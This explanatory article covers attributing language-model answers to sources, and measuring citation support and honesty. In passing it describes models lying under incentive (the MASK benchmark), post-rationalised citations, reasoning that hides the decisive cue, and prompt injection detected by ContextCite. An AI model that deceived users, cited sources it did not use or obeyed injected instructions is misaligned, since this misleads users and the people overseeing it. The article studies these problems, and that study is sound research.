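# Attributable and factual AI: tracing where a language model's answers come from and estimating whether they are true

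## What do "attributable" and "factual" mean for a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to answer questions about medicine, law, travel and their own files. Researchers use "attribution" for the question of which documents, among those the model learned from or received, led to an answer, and "factuality" for whether the answer is true. They use both words in more than one sense.

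### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a whole word and sometimes part of one. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36.

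The odds depend on the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns the text so far into probabilities. Training sets these numbers. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and scores each prediction with a number called the loss. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. The gradient then shows how much the loss would rise or fall if each parameter moved slightly. Training software shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody ordinarily records which document moved which parameter, which is a large part of why it is hard to trace an answer back to its training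 data. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter round of training on selected examples that teaches the model to follow instructions or do a particular job.

After training, the parameters stay fixed in ordinary use. New information can reach the model only through its context, which is everything it receives at the time of the question: the prompt, earlier messages and tool results. In retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages on the web or in the user's files and adds them to the context before the model answers. *Attribution in the Age of AI*, a July 2026 essay from Creative Commons, the organisation behind the open licences of that name, credits retrieval with making citations practical. Claude, for example, works from retrieved text in numbered chunks and can cite the chunks that support a claim. But the answer may also draw on information stored in the parameters during training,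 which these citations do not cover.

### Support and cause

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, pointed out that two research communities were using the word "attribution" for unrelated techniques. People who worked on citations meant finding a source that supports an answer, whether or not the model used it. The paper calls this corroborative attribution. People who worked on training data meant finding the examples that caused the model to give an answer, even if they don't support it, which the paper calls contributive attribution.

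Both kinds of attribution fit one framework with six parts. A model takes an input, such as "What is the diameter of the moon?", and returns an output, such as "3,475 kilometers". An attributable unit is a stretch of the output that needs a source, read together with the question. Here the unit is the whole answer, but a longer sentence may need splitting. For example, a sentence that describes Barack Obama in 2010 as both president and father of two children makes two claims, which different sources may support. The attribution domain is the collection searched for sources, such as the training data or the web. The evaluator is a rule that takes one unit and one source and returns a score. The attributions of an answer are all the pairs (*z*, *s*) for which *v*(*z*, *s*) ≥ α, where *z* is a unit, *s* is a source, *v* is the evaluator and α is a cutoff. The two kinds of attribution differ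 mainly in the choice of *v*.

A corroborative evaluator compares the content of an answer with the content of a source. Under the strictest test, the source must contain the answer word for word; under a looser one, the answer can paraphrase something in the source. The most common test is entailment: a passage entails a claim when anyone who accepts the passage must accept the claim. The reverse need not hold. "The Moon is 3,475 kilometers across" entails "the Moon is at least 3,000 kilometers across", but the second statement doesn't entail the first. Human judges or specialised models have to apply the test, and with ordinary language it is always somewhat approximate. The evaluation doesn't involve the model that produced the answer, so the same sources would support the same answer to the same question if a different model had given it.

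A contributive evaluator depends entirely on the model, because it tests how the model's answer would change if the model were retrained without the source. Worledge and colleagues describe two ways to compare the results. One measures the change in the loss on the original answer. The other checks whether the new answer still entails the original one. Suppose the original answer is "3,475 kilometers". If the retrained model answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the exact figure is lost, so the source counts as a cause. If it answers "3,475,000 meters", the meaning is the same and the source does not count. The two comparisons can disagree. If removing a source cuts the probability of "3,475 kilometers" from 90% to 60%, the loss rises, but the model may well still give the same answer. Existing methods measured the loss, and in 2023 Worledge and colleagues knew of none for language models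 that tested the change in meaning.

Retraining a large model for every document is infeasible, so training data attribution estimates each training example's influence, meaning how much adding or removing that example would change an output. Influence functions, the best-known formula for this, give an estimate without retraining. The same idea applies to passages in the context, where testing influence takes far less computation because one can delete a passage from the prompt and run the model again. Worledge and colleagues covered this extension only in an appendix. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues built on it in *ContextCite*, a method for tracing answers to passages in the context, and contributive attribution now commonly covers both training data and context. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*,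 also include attribution to the model's internal components, which identifies the mechanism behind an answer but not a source.

Support and cause are independent of each other, so there are four possible cases. Four imaginary documents illustrate them for the answer "3,475 kilometers".

| Document | Entails the answer? | Answer of a model trained without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encyclopedia entry, the only text in the training data with the Moon's diameter | Yes | "At least 3,000 kilometers" | Supports and caused |
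| A space agency's fact sheet with the same figure, published after training | Yes | "3,475 kilometers" | Supports only |
| A set of quiz answers in the training data, all exact figures, none about the Moon | No | "At least 3,000 kilometers" | Caused only |
| An onion soup recipe in the training data | No | "3,475 kilometers" | Neither |

A footnote pointing to the fact sheet would be a good citation but a wrong account of where the answer came from. The quiz contained no astronomy, but it changed the answer by teaching the model to give exact figures rather than vague ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give a more troubling example of cause without support, in which a model misreads a passage in its context and produces a false statement. A search for causes leads to the misread passage, while a search for support may find nothing because no passage backs the statement.

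The encyclopedia entry counts as a cause only because no other text in the example gives the Moon's diameter. Real training data would contain that figure many times. Removing any one copy would probably not change the answer, so a strict one-at-a-time test would find no cause among the copies, even though together they cause the answer. Worledge and colleagues raise a related worry that a single document in such a large collection may not noticeably change even the loss, and they suggest measuring groups of documents instead.

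### Factual, honest and calibrated

An answer can be false even if a source both supports and caused it. If the encyclopedia had misprinted the diameter as 3,745 kilometers, the model might have repeated the error. A supporting source is good evidence of truth only if the collection it comes from is reliable and up to date.

A statement is factual if it is true. Honesty is a different property. In a call for research on the subject, the AI researcher Owain Evans defines a truthful system as one that avoids false statements and an honest system as one that asserts only what it believes. A system that believes the Earth is flat and says so is honest but wrong. If it has the same belief but answers "round" to score well on a science quiz, it is right but dishonest. People can also be honest without being truthful. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of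 a capable football referee who makes a wrong offside call because a linesman made an honest mistake.

What "believes" means is clear enough for a referee but not for a language model. Evans asks whether a model knows that the answer to a question is yes if it can predict that a scientist would say yes and a layperson no. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) avoid this difficulty with a working definition, under which a model's belief is the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. They gave each model a prompt with an incentive to assert something false, then asked it about the same fact three times in neutral terms. They measured honesty by whether the statement made under pressure matched the belief, and accuracy by whether the belief matched the truth. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing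 power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that a test of accuracy cannot replace a test of honesty.

Some researchers do not accept that a model's behaviour is sufficient evidence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats honesty as a usable concept where researchers can work out from a model's internals what it assesses as true, and as "operationally undefined" where they cannot.

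Authors also define these words differently. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's models should behave, uses "truthful" for sincerely asserting only what one believes, which Evans calls "honest". *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines "honesty" to include both stating what one believes and stating what is accurate. Authors also disagree about what counts as lying. Anthropic does not count a persuasive essay written at a user's request as a lie, because the user and the model both know that it does not express the model's own view. Ren and colleagues include prompts for texts that could mislead an outside audience, such as press statements, and some of what they count as lying might be honest under Anthropic's rule.

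A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model marks 100 of its answers "80% sure". If 80 of them are right, the model is calibrated at that level, because 80% confidence implies about 20 errors. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident, and if 95 are right, it is underconfident. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, and it does not require much knowledge. A model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% confidence will be almost perfectly calibrated, even though its answers are useless.

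The probability of a particular string of words also differs from confidence in a claim. Evans contrasts the chance that it will rain next week with the chance that a model writes "Next week it will rain". In the Moon example, a model may divide its probability among "3,475 kilometers", "3,475 km" and "roughly 3,475 kilometers", so that each wording has a low probability even though together they account for nearly all of it.

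### Who needs which

A reader who wants to check a claim needs support for it. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) describes a traveller who asks an airline's chatbot about a bereavement fare and is told that there are 90 days to claim it. The rule does not exist, and the airline refuses the refund. The example is based on a real case in which Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot's misinformation. Such an output is commonly called a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. A link to the airline's actual policy would have exposed the error, and one good source is enough for such a check. Calibrated confidence would also help by indicating which answers most need checking.

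A developer tracing an error needs to know its cause, and a supporting web page doesn't explain why the model went wrong. But the cause alone may not be enough, because training data attribution methods sometimes pick out examples unrelated to the subject of the answer, and deleting those may not remove the false claim. Worledge and colleagues therefore recommend looking for training examples that both influenced the error and support it. Developers also have a separate reason to want honesty. Evans expects that advanced systems may act in ways too complex for people to evaluate, so people would have to rely partly on the system's own account of the consequences.

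Authors and publishers who seek credit or payment have the most demanding requirement. They need a method that identifies every source that influenced an answer and gives the same list each time anyone runs it, because a contributor missing from the list won't be paid. Current practice falls far short of this. Creative Commons cites a study led by the AI Disclosures Project in which more than 30% of responses from leading search-enabled models carried no attribution, and notes that even a correctly identified training example is unlikely to have its author's name attached. Some payment schemes avoid the problem by not requiring proof of influence. Perplexity's Comet Plus, for example, pays participating publishers when an answer cites their content, among other triggers, though the cited page may have had no effect on the answer.

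Auditors need different evidence depending on what they are auditing. To show that a model has memorised a text, they need an exact match between the output and a training document, and evidence that the document influenced the output. To confirm that a developer has removed someone's personal data after a request under European privacy law, they need to find that the data no longer influences the model, and that finding is only as reliable as the method's ability to detect any remaining influence. Buyers in law, medicine and finance increasingly ask for records of what each output drew on. The EU's AI Act and a California statute require a public summary of the data used to develop a model as a whole, which cannot be used to trace a particular answer to its source. The UK's competition regulator came closer to requiring attribution for individual answers in June 2026, when it required Google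 to take steps to attribute its search content clearly and accurately.

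## Do the sources a model cites support what it says?

The numbered links in a chatbot's answer are corroborative attribution, which means each should lead to a page that supports the sentence before it. A reader can check this by opening the page and looking for the claim, without knowing anything about the model. Researchers have developed scores that automate this check, and journalists and academics have run versions of it on commercial products. In the newest tests, most links lead to a real page, but a sizeable share of those pages do not support the claim.

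### How a system produces citations

In the simplest design, the system first retrieves passages, numbers them, and puts them in the model's context with the question and an instruction to cite. The model then writes the answer and the citations together. It predicts a marker such as "[2]" the same way it predicts any other text, and software later turns the marker into a link. This process doesn't guarantee that passage 2 contains the claim it is cited for. In a variant, the model searches as it writes, sending a query, reading the best passage, writing a sentence with a citation, and then searching again.

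In other systems, the model first answers from its parameters, and a program then finds the passage that best matches each sentence and attaches it as a citation. A system can also quote its source word for word, which lets software confirm that the quotation appears on the page. This check rules out an invented source, but a genuine quotation may still not support the conclusion the model draws from it.

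An early system, OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web through a text-only browser and collected passages to cite. Another, DeepMind's GopherCite (2022), supported its answers with verbatim quotations. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* that both projects relied on commercial search engines, closed models and human raters, which made their results hard to reproduce. The paper introduced a public test called ALCE, which scores citations automatically.

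### Measuring support

Any such score needs a definition of support. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) provides the standard one, in a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources. A sentence *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary listener would agree with the statement "According to *P*, *s*".

Suppose someone asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". That answer doesn't say who "he" is or when he was 25, so the assessor first rewrites it as "George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out". The source is an encyclopedia paragraph that gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The paragraph doesn't state his age, but the dates imply it, so the assessor counts the answer as supported.

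It is sometimes unclear whether a source supports an answer. A source may give the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, while the system's answer gives the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the listener has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the cinema versions. Because listeners differ in what they know, Rashkin and colleagues ask for agreement only "with a chosen level of confidence".

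ALCE applies a similar test to whole answers. It has 3,000 questions, some answerable from Wikipedia and others from a large collection of web pages, which Gao and colleagues cut into 100-word passages. It measures citation recall, the share of sentences that their cited passages fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that contribute to that support.

A sentence has a recall of 1 if it cites at least one passage and the cited passages, read together, entail it. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not entail the sentence alone but the other cited passages together do. A citation has a precision of 1 if it is not irrelevant and its sentence has a recall of 1. An answer's recall is the average over its sentences, and its precision is the average over its citations.

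An imaginary answer about the Moon, with four sentences and five citations, shows how this works.

| Sentence | Cited page | What the page states | Sentence fully supported? | Citation counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Moon is 3,475 kilometers across." | Fact sheet | The same figure | Yes | Yes |
| "It orbits the Earth in about 27 days." | Encyclopedia | An orbit of 27.3 days | Yes | Yes |
| "Twelve people have walked on it." | Mission history | The names of all twelve | Yes | Yes |
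| (same sentence) | Geology article | Nothing about astronauts | Yes, by the mission history | No |
| "The last of them left in December 1972." | Museum page | The landings ended in 1972 | No | No |

The cited pages fully support three of the four sentences, so recall is 75%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%. The last sentence is true, but the museum page supports only the year and does not give the month, so the sentence gets no credit toward recall and its citation gets none toward precision.

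Under the rule for irrelevance, citations still count when their sources support a claim only in combination. If one page gave Harrison's birth date and another gave the album's release date, neither alone would establish that he was 25. Removing either would leave the claim unsupported, so both citations would count.

A system that copies out the first passage it finds and cites it will get almost perfect citation recall and precision, even if the passage doesn't answer the question. Gao and colleagues therefore score fluency and correctness separately.

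### Letting a model judge

People can apply these tests, but reading thousands of passages is slow and expensive. ALCE instead uses TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters. Other researchers had made it by fine-tuning a language model on pairs of texts labeled for whether the first entails the second. TRUE takes the cited passages and the sentence as input, and returns 1 if the passages entail the sentence and 0 if they don't.

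Gao and colleagues found that ALCE's automatic verdicts agreed with those of human raters on 85.1% of the judgements for recall and 77.6% of those for precision. Automatic precision tends to be too low because the entailment model doesn't recognise partial support. If a sentence cites one page that proves all of it and another that confirms half of it, a human rater would accept the second page as useful. The entailment model returns 0 for that page, and since the first page is sufficient, ALCE marks the second as irrelevant.

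The entailment model's errors matter more when a developer also uses it to improve a system. In one experiment, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question, and the researchers kept the one with the highest automatic recall, as scored by the entailment model. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, this raised automatic recall from 75.3% to 83.9%. Recall judged by human raters rose from 74.7% to 79.3%, so roughly half of the apparent gain came from answers that the entailment model scored higher even though they were not better supported.

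Despite these flaws, the scores can still show large differences between methods. On the same type of question, with a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023, citation recall was 73.6% when the system retrieved passages first, 58.3% when it searched while writing and 26.7% when it wrote first and looked for support later. On a harder set of "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, writing first had a citation recall of only 15.5%, but its answers covered 18.6% of the points in the reference answers, compared with 12.0% for answers written from retrieved passages. Irrelevant passages distracted the model when it retrieved first, while the correct sentences it wrote without sources often resembled none of the passages the search found.

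Those models are long obsolete, but somewhat newer ones also scored low. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B reached 61.4% recall and 58.1% precision on ALCE. The researchers then removed its citations and had an add-on to a much smaller model, Granite-3.2-8B, supply new ones for the finished text. Recall fell to 54.8%, while precision rose to 65.9%. This suggests that adding citations afterwards can work, and that the poor result in 2023 came largely from writing the answer without any sources.

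### Audits of search assistants

Benchmarks test models on a fixed collection of passages, but the products people use search the live web, where pages move, disappear and get copied.

In March 2025 Columbia Journalism Review published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a test of eight AI search tools by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The tools were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Grok-2, a beta version of Grok-3, and Gemini. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok-3 94%. ChatGPT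 misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers.

These figures don't measure how often citations in ordinary answers fail, because few people paste in an excerpt and ask where it came from. The researchers also ran each query only once, and some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. A tool that could not reach an article should have declined to answer, but most of the tools rarely did. The developers have since updated these products, and xAI has replaced both Grok models.

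*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union produced with the BBC, tested assistants in conditions closer to normal use. In May and June 2025, staff at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, more than for any other criterion, and significant inaccuracies in 20%.

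Gemini accounts for much of the 31%. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The combined rate for the other three was about 18%. The category also includes answers with no links, which made up 42% of Gemini's answers, so 31% is not the share of answers whose citations failed to support them. Each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and Gemini often responded with phrases like "according to NPR" while linking to another outlet or to nothing. The EBU thinks the request may have caused this, so Gemini might do better on questions without it.

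In the study, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI had already moved free users to GPT-5 by the time the study came out in October 2025, and both companies have released several newer models since. There was already some evidence of progress. The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier, and the share of answers in the BBC's sample with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds.

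In a more recent test, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results, the answers were usually right, but the charity's chief executive described them as often incomplete or poorly sourced. The test measured accuracy, consistency and timeliness, but did not produce a rate of citation support comparable with the EBU's.

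### Audits of research agents

Most of the 2026 work on citations is about research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with dozens of references. Audits of these agents check separately whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. Older audits often combined the two checks.

On the first check, results range from good to nearly perfect. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models fabricated between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of agents on unsolved biomedical questions, the agents invented only about 35 of 4,863 identifiers (0.7%) for papers and clinical trials. Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 invented almost none. GLM-5.1, since replaced by a newer version, did much worse. Only 84.7% of its identifiers were genuine, and the invented ones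 were mostly trial numbers it produced from memory.

Models do worse on the second check. In *OpenBioRQ*, 15.9% of the real citations did not support the claim. That number is less certain than the first because the judge was a language model, GLM-5.1, that read only the title and abstract of each paper. It could wrongly reject a claim that rests on a detail in the full text. But *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), which tested 14 models from three major providers and open-source projects, found the same pattern with a different method. Among the strongest models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, yet factual accuracy ranged from 39% to 77%. Accuracy fell as the agents searched more deeply, while the other two measures stayed stable, so a longer list of working links does not mean a report is better supported. The paper attributes the drop in accuracy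 to information overload.

Support scores can also be too high if they leave out dead links. Suppose one in ten cited pages does not exist, and nine in ten of the rest support their claims. A test that checks only the pages it can open would give a score of 90%, but only 81% of all the citations support their claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* raises this objection to an earlier benchmark that put citation accuracy at 78% for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search.

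A cardiology study from August 2026 tested more recent models. According to a summary in Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), Shin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 literature reviews with web search on, then checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, the main index of medical papers. They found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. Only 0.6% of the errors were pure fabrications, while 77% were valid PubMed numbers that led to an article other than the one cited. A wrong number is a serious fault in a bibliography, but it doesn't mean the claim lacks support, since the paper that the text describes may exist and may back the claim. All three companies have since released newer models.

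Software can catch mistakes of this kind relatively easily. In the same study, experts reviewed a sample of 270 references, 62 of which were faulty. A checking procedure that also used a language model flagged 60 of the faulty references and wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the sound ones. It is unclear whether it would do as well outside cardiology.

### How citations go wrong

The most basic failure is citing a real page that does not contain the claim. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked what China exports, ChatGPT gave a detailed answer and cited two sources, but many of its figures were in neither. Perplexity claimed that the German news programme *Tagesschau* describes Viktor Orbán's rule as "authoritarian and illiberal", but the page it cited did not describe it that way. Other citations seem to be there only for show, and the Finnish broadcaster Yle called these "ceremonial citations".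 Asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The others included a 2012 article on a mumps outbreak.

A broken or invented link is easier to notice, because it leads to an error page. In the Tow Center's test, 154 of Grok-3's 200 answers cited links that led to error pages, in some cases after Grok had identified the article correctly. Such links can still mislead readers. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK found invented links to its own site and worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted articles on controversial subjects.

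Sometimes a model cites a copy of an article instead of the original. Perplexity Pro cited republished versions of *Texas Tribune* articles in three out of ten queries, although Perplexity had a partnership with the *Tribune*. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article whose publisher had blocked ChatGPT's crawler. Testing whether the cited page supports the answer cannot detect this fault, because the copy supports everything the original does. The original publisher loses both the credit and the visit.

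A sentence can also be true but name the wrong source. When asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini wrote that CBC News reports highlighted the role of climate change, and linked to an article by NPR, a different broadcaster. The science may well be right, but CBC's evaluators could not find the statements in its coverage, except in interviews with experts. A reader who checked only the science would miss this error, and CBC would appear to have taken a position that it had only reported.

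### Whether readers open the links

Citations can protect readers only if somebody checks them. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The figure comes from a British survey by the Association of Online Publishers, a trade body. According to the Brussels Times, 26% of users said they click on the links that chatbots provide, compared with 34% for Google's AI search mode and 41% for ordinary search results. Records of actual clicks would be better evidence, because these figures are self-reported and publishers have an interest in showing that chatbots take visitors away from them.

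The same survey suggests that many readers judge an answer by the name of the source it cites. If they recognised the source as trustworthy, 90% said they would believe the chatbot. The share fell to 25% for a source they considered neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, and to 10% for one they distrusted. About a third of users said they look no further when an answer cites a highly trusted source. This is risky because the audits show that an answer may cite a respected outlet for a claim the outlet never made. *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (Silvello, 2026) cites research by Ding and colleagues, who found that people place too much trust in answers with citations, even when the citations are random. A bad citation may therefore be worse than none, because it can make readers more confident in a claim it doesn't support.

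### What support leaves open

A cited page can support a claim and still be wrong. In 2026 Full Fact asked several chatbots whether Prince William had challenged the Mayor of London over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but added a false claim that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, with links to fake news articles. Such a citation can pass the "according to" test, which covers only what the page states. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of the test and recommended assessing the source's quality separately. Assistants do not reliably assess the quality of their sources. Journalists in the EBU study found assistants presenting satire as fact and citing a Czech website that the army's intelligence service had identified as a channel for Russian disinformation.

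A page can support an answer even if the model didn't use it. If a system writes its answer before searching for sources, the page it cites cannot have caused the answer. Even if the system retrieves the page first, the model may have learned the fact in training and would have written the same sentence without the page. Silvello notes that a cited document may not be the one the model relied on. Readers can't determine whether the model used the page by comparing it with the sentence, and the numbered link looks the same either way.

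## Can a model tell which of its inputs changed its answer?

One can test whether a model used a passage by deleting it from the context, asking the question again and comparing the two answers. This removal test needs no retraining, but a person who receives a single answer from a chatbot usually can't run it and can only ask the model what its answer depended on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) found in *Did the Model Use That?* that leading commercial models report this poorly, while much smaller models can learn to report it fairly well from the results of removal tests.

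### Deleting sentences at random

The simplest version of the test, called leave-one-out, deletes one sentence at a time and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls. It needs one model run per sentence, which is slow for long documents. The Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA, a common question-answering benchmark, average 166 sentences, and the longest has 872. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only a few dozen runs because it deletes many sentences at once.

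ContextCite first splits the context into sentences. It then makes 32 or more altered copies of the context, keeping or dropping each sentence at random with equal odds. For each copy, the model computes the probability of the original answer, word for word, without writing a new one. The program converts each probability *p* into log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which turns 90% into about 2.2, 50% into 0 and 10% into −2.2. Log-odds can take any value, so they suit a formula that adds up separate effects better than probabilities do. The last step fits this formula to the results:

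log-odds ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if the copy kept sentence *i* and 0 if it didn't, *b* is a constant, and the weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's attribution score. In one example the context has 98 sentences, so 32 runs are too few to determine all the weights by ordinary regression. ContextCite uses LASSO, a variant that penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences the statement depends on, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

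For example, when the researchers asked Llama-3-70B which artist had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, it answered Steven Wilson. The highest score, 7.96, went to the description of Wilson's 2011 album, and the next, 5.17, to a list of artists he has worked with. According to the fit, a score of 7.96 means the sentence multiplies the odds of the answer by about 2,900.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the scores in two ways. First, they deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. Second, they made new random deletions, predicted the effect of each by adding up the scores of the remaining sentences, and checked whether the predictions ranked the deletions in the right order. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and three other methods, based on the model's attention weights, its gradients,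 or the similarity between each sentence and the answer. The main tests used two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and a more limited test on Llama-3-70B gave similar results.

ContextCite can also expose prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page to hijack a model that reads it. It ranked the planted text as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. In one apparent failure, the researchers had planted text to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, but ContextCite gave the top score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the planted text, so ContextCite had found the real cause.

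ContextCite can miss indirect causes. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, so deleting the source of the birth year may not affect the second. Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. For example, if the program drops a sentence about Charlie, a later "He" that referred to Charlie may then seem to refer to someone else. The 32 extra runs also make an explanation take 32 times as much computation as the answer, although they can all run at once. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) describes an alternative that uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, instead of a fitted formula.

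### When two passages give the same answer

Repeated passages in the context cause the same problem for removal tests as repeated training documents do. Suppose the context contains two passages, A and B, that both give the Moon's diameter, and the model doesn't otherwise know it. The table shows made-up probabilities for the answer and the predictions of the best-fitting formula of the kind ContextCite uses, fitted without the LASSO penalty.

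| Passages in the context | Actual probability of the answer | Probability predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90% | 96% |
| A only | 90% | 75% |
| B only | 90% | 75% |
| Neither | 10% | 25% |

Leave-one-out compares the first row with the second and third. There is no difference, so both passages get a score of zero. Random deletion does better here because it drops both passages in a quarter of the copies, so the formula gives each of them credit. But the formula wrongly predicts that losing one passage would make the answer less likely. With ten such passages instead of two, random deletion would drop all ten in only one of every 1,024 copies on average, so a program that made 32 copies would have about a 3% chance of finding any effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected repetition to cause errors of this kind, and suggest holding back a few deletions to check whether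 the formula predicts their effects.

Researchers disagree about what score a repeated passage should get. One option is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each contributor adds when it joins, across every possible joining order. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of three AI agents that each supply the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. The first to join adds all 14 points and the others add nothing, so each agent's average is about 4.7. Leave-one-out gives each agent zero, because the other two still supply the answer when it is removed.

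Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, take the opposite view, that repetition should not earn credit. In their example, someone asks the way to a café. Person A says to turn left, person B repeats the advice, and the listener turns left. They want an explanation that gives A the credit and B almost none. However, their score measures only the information a passage adds to everything else in the context, so if A and B say exactly the same thing, neither adds anything and both get zero.

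Which score is better depends on its use. A publisher seeking payment would want a share of the credit even if a competitor had published the same fact. An engineer shortening a prompt may only need to know that one passage is dispensable, but must test again after each deletion, because each copy seems dispensable only while the other remains. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) notes that real retrieval systems don't always filter out sentences with the same meaning, so leave-one-out is faster but less robust.

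### Citations and reasoning as evidence of use

A model's own citations are weak evidence of which sources it used, because it may have answered from memory and then looked for a page that agreed. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. It defines a faithful citation as one whose document was in the context, supports the statement and helped to cause it.

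Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command-R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. In Cohere's procedure, the model writes its answer without citations, then writes it again with them. After each answer, the researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited a document for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The phrase alone stated no fact, so it did not justify a citation. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

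The paper's abstract overstates this result by saying that "up to 57% of the citations" lack faithfulness. The experiment measured how often the model cited a document after a phrase was pasted into it, and a relevant document might have supported the statement without that phrase. It also covered only one model, which is now old. Still, it shows that a model can cite a document because the words match, even when the document played no part in the answer.

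Many models also write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. This reasoning, called a chain of thought, can leave out the factor that decided the answer. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can take an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then write reasoning that justifies it on other grounds. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on reasoning models by Chen and colleagues as further evidence that models leave out cues that influenced them.

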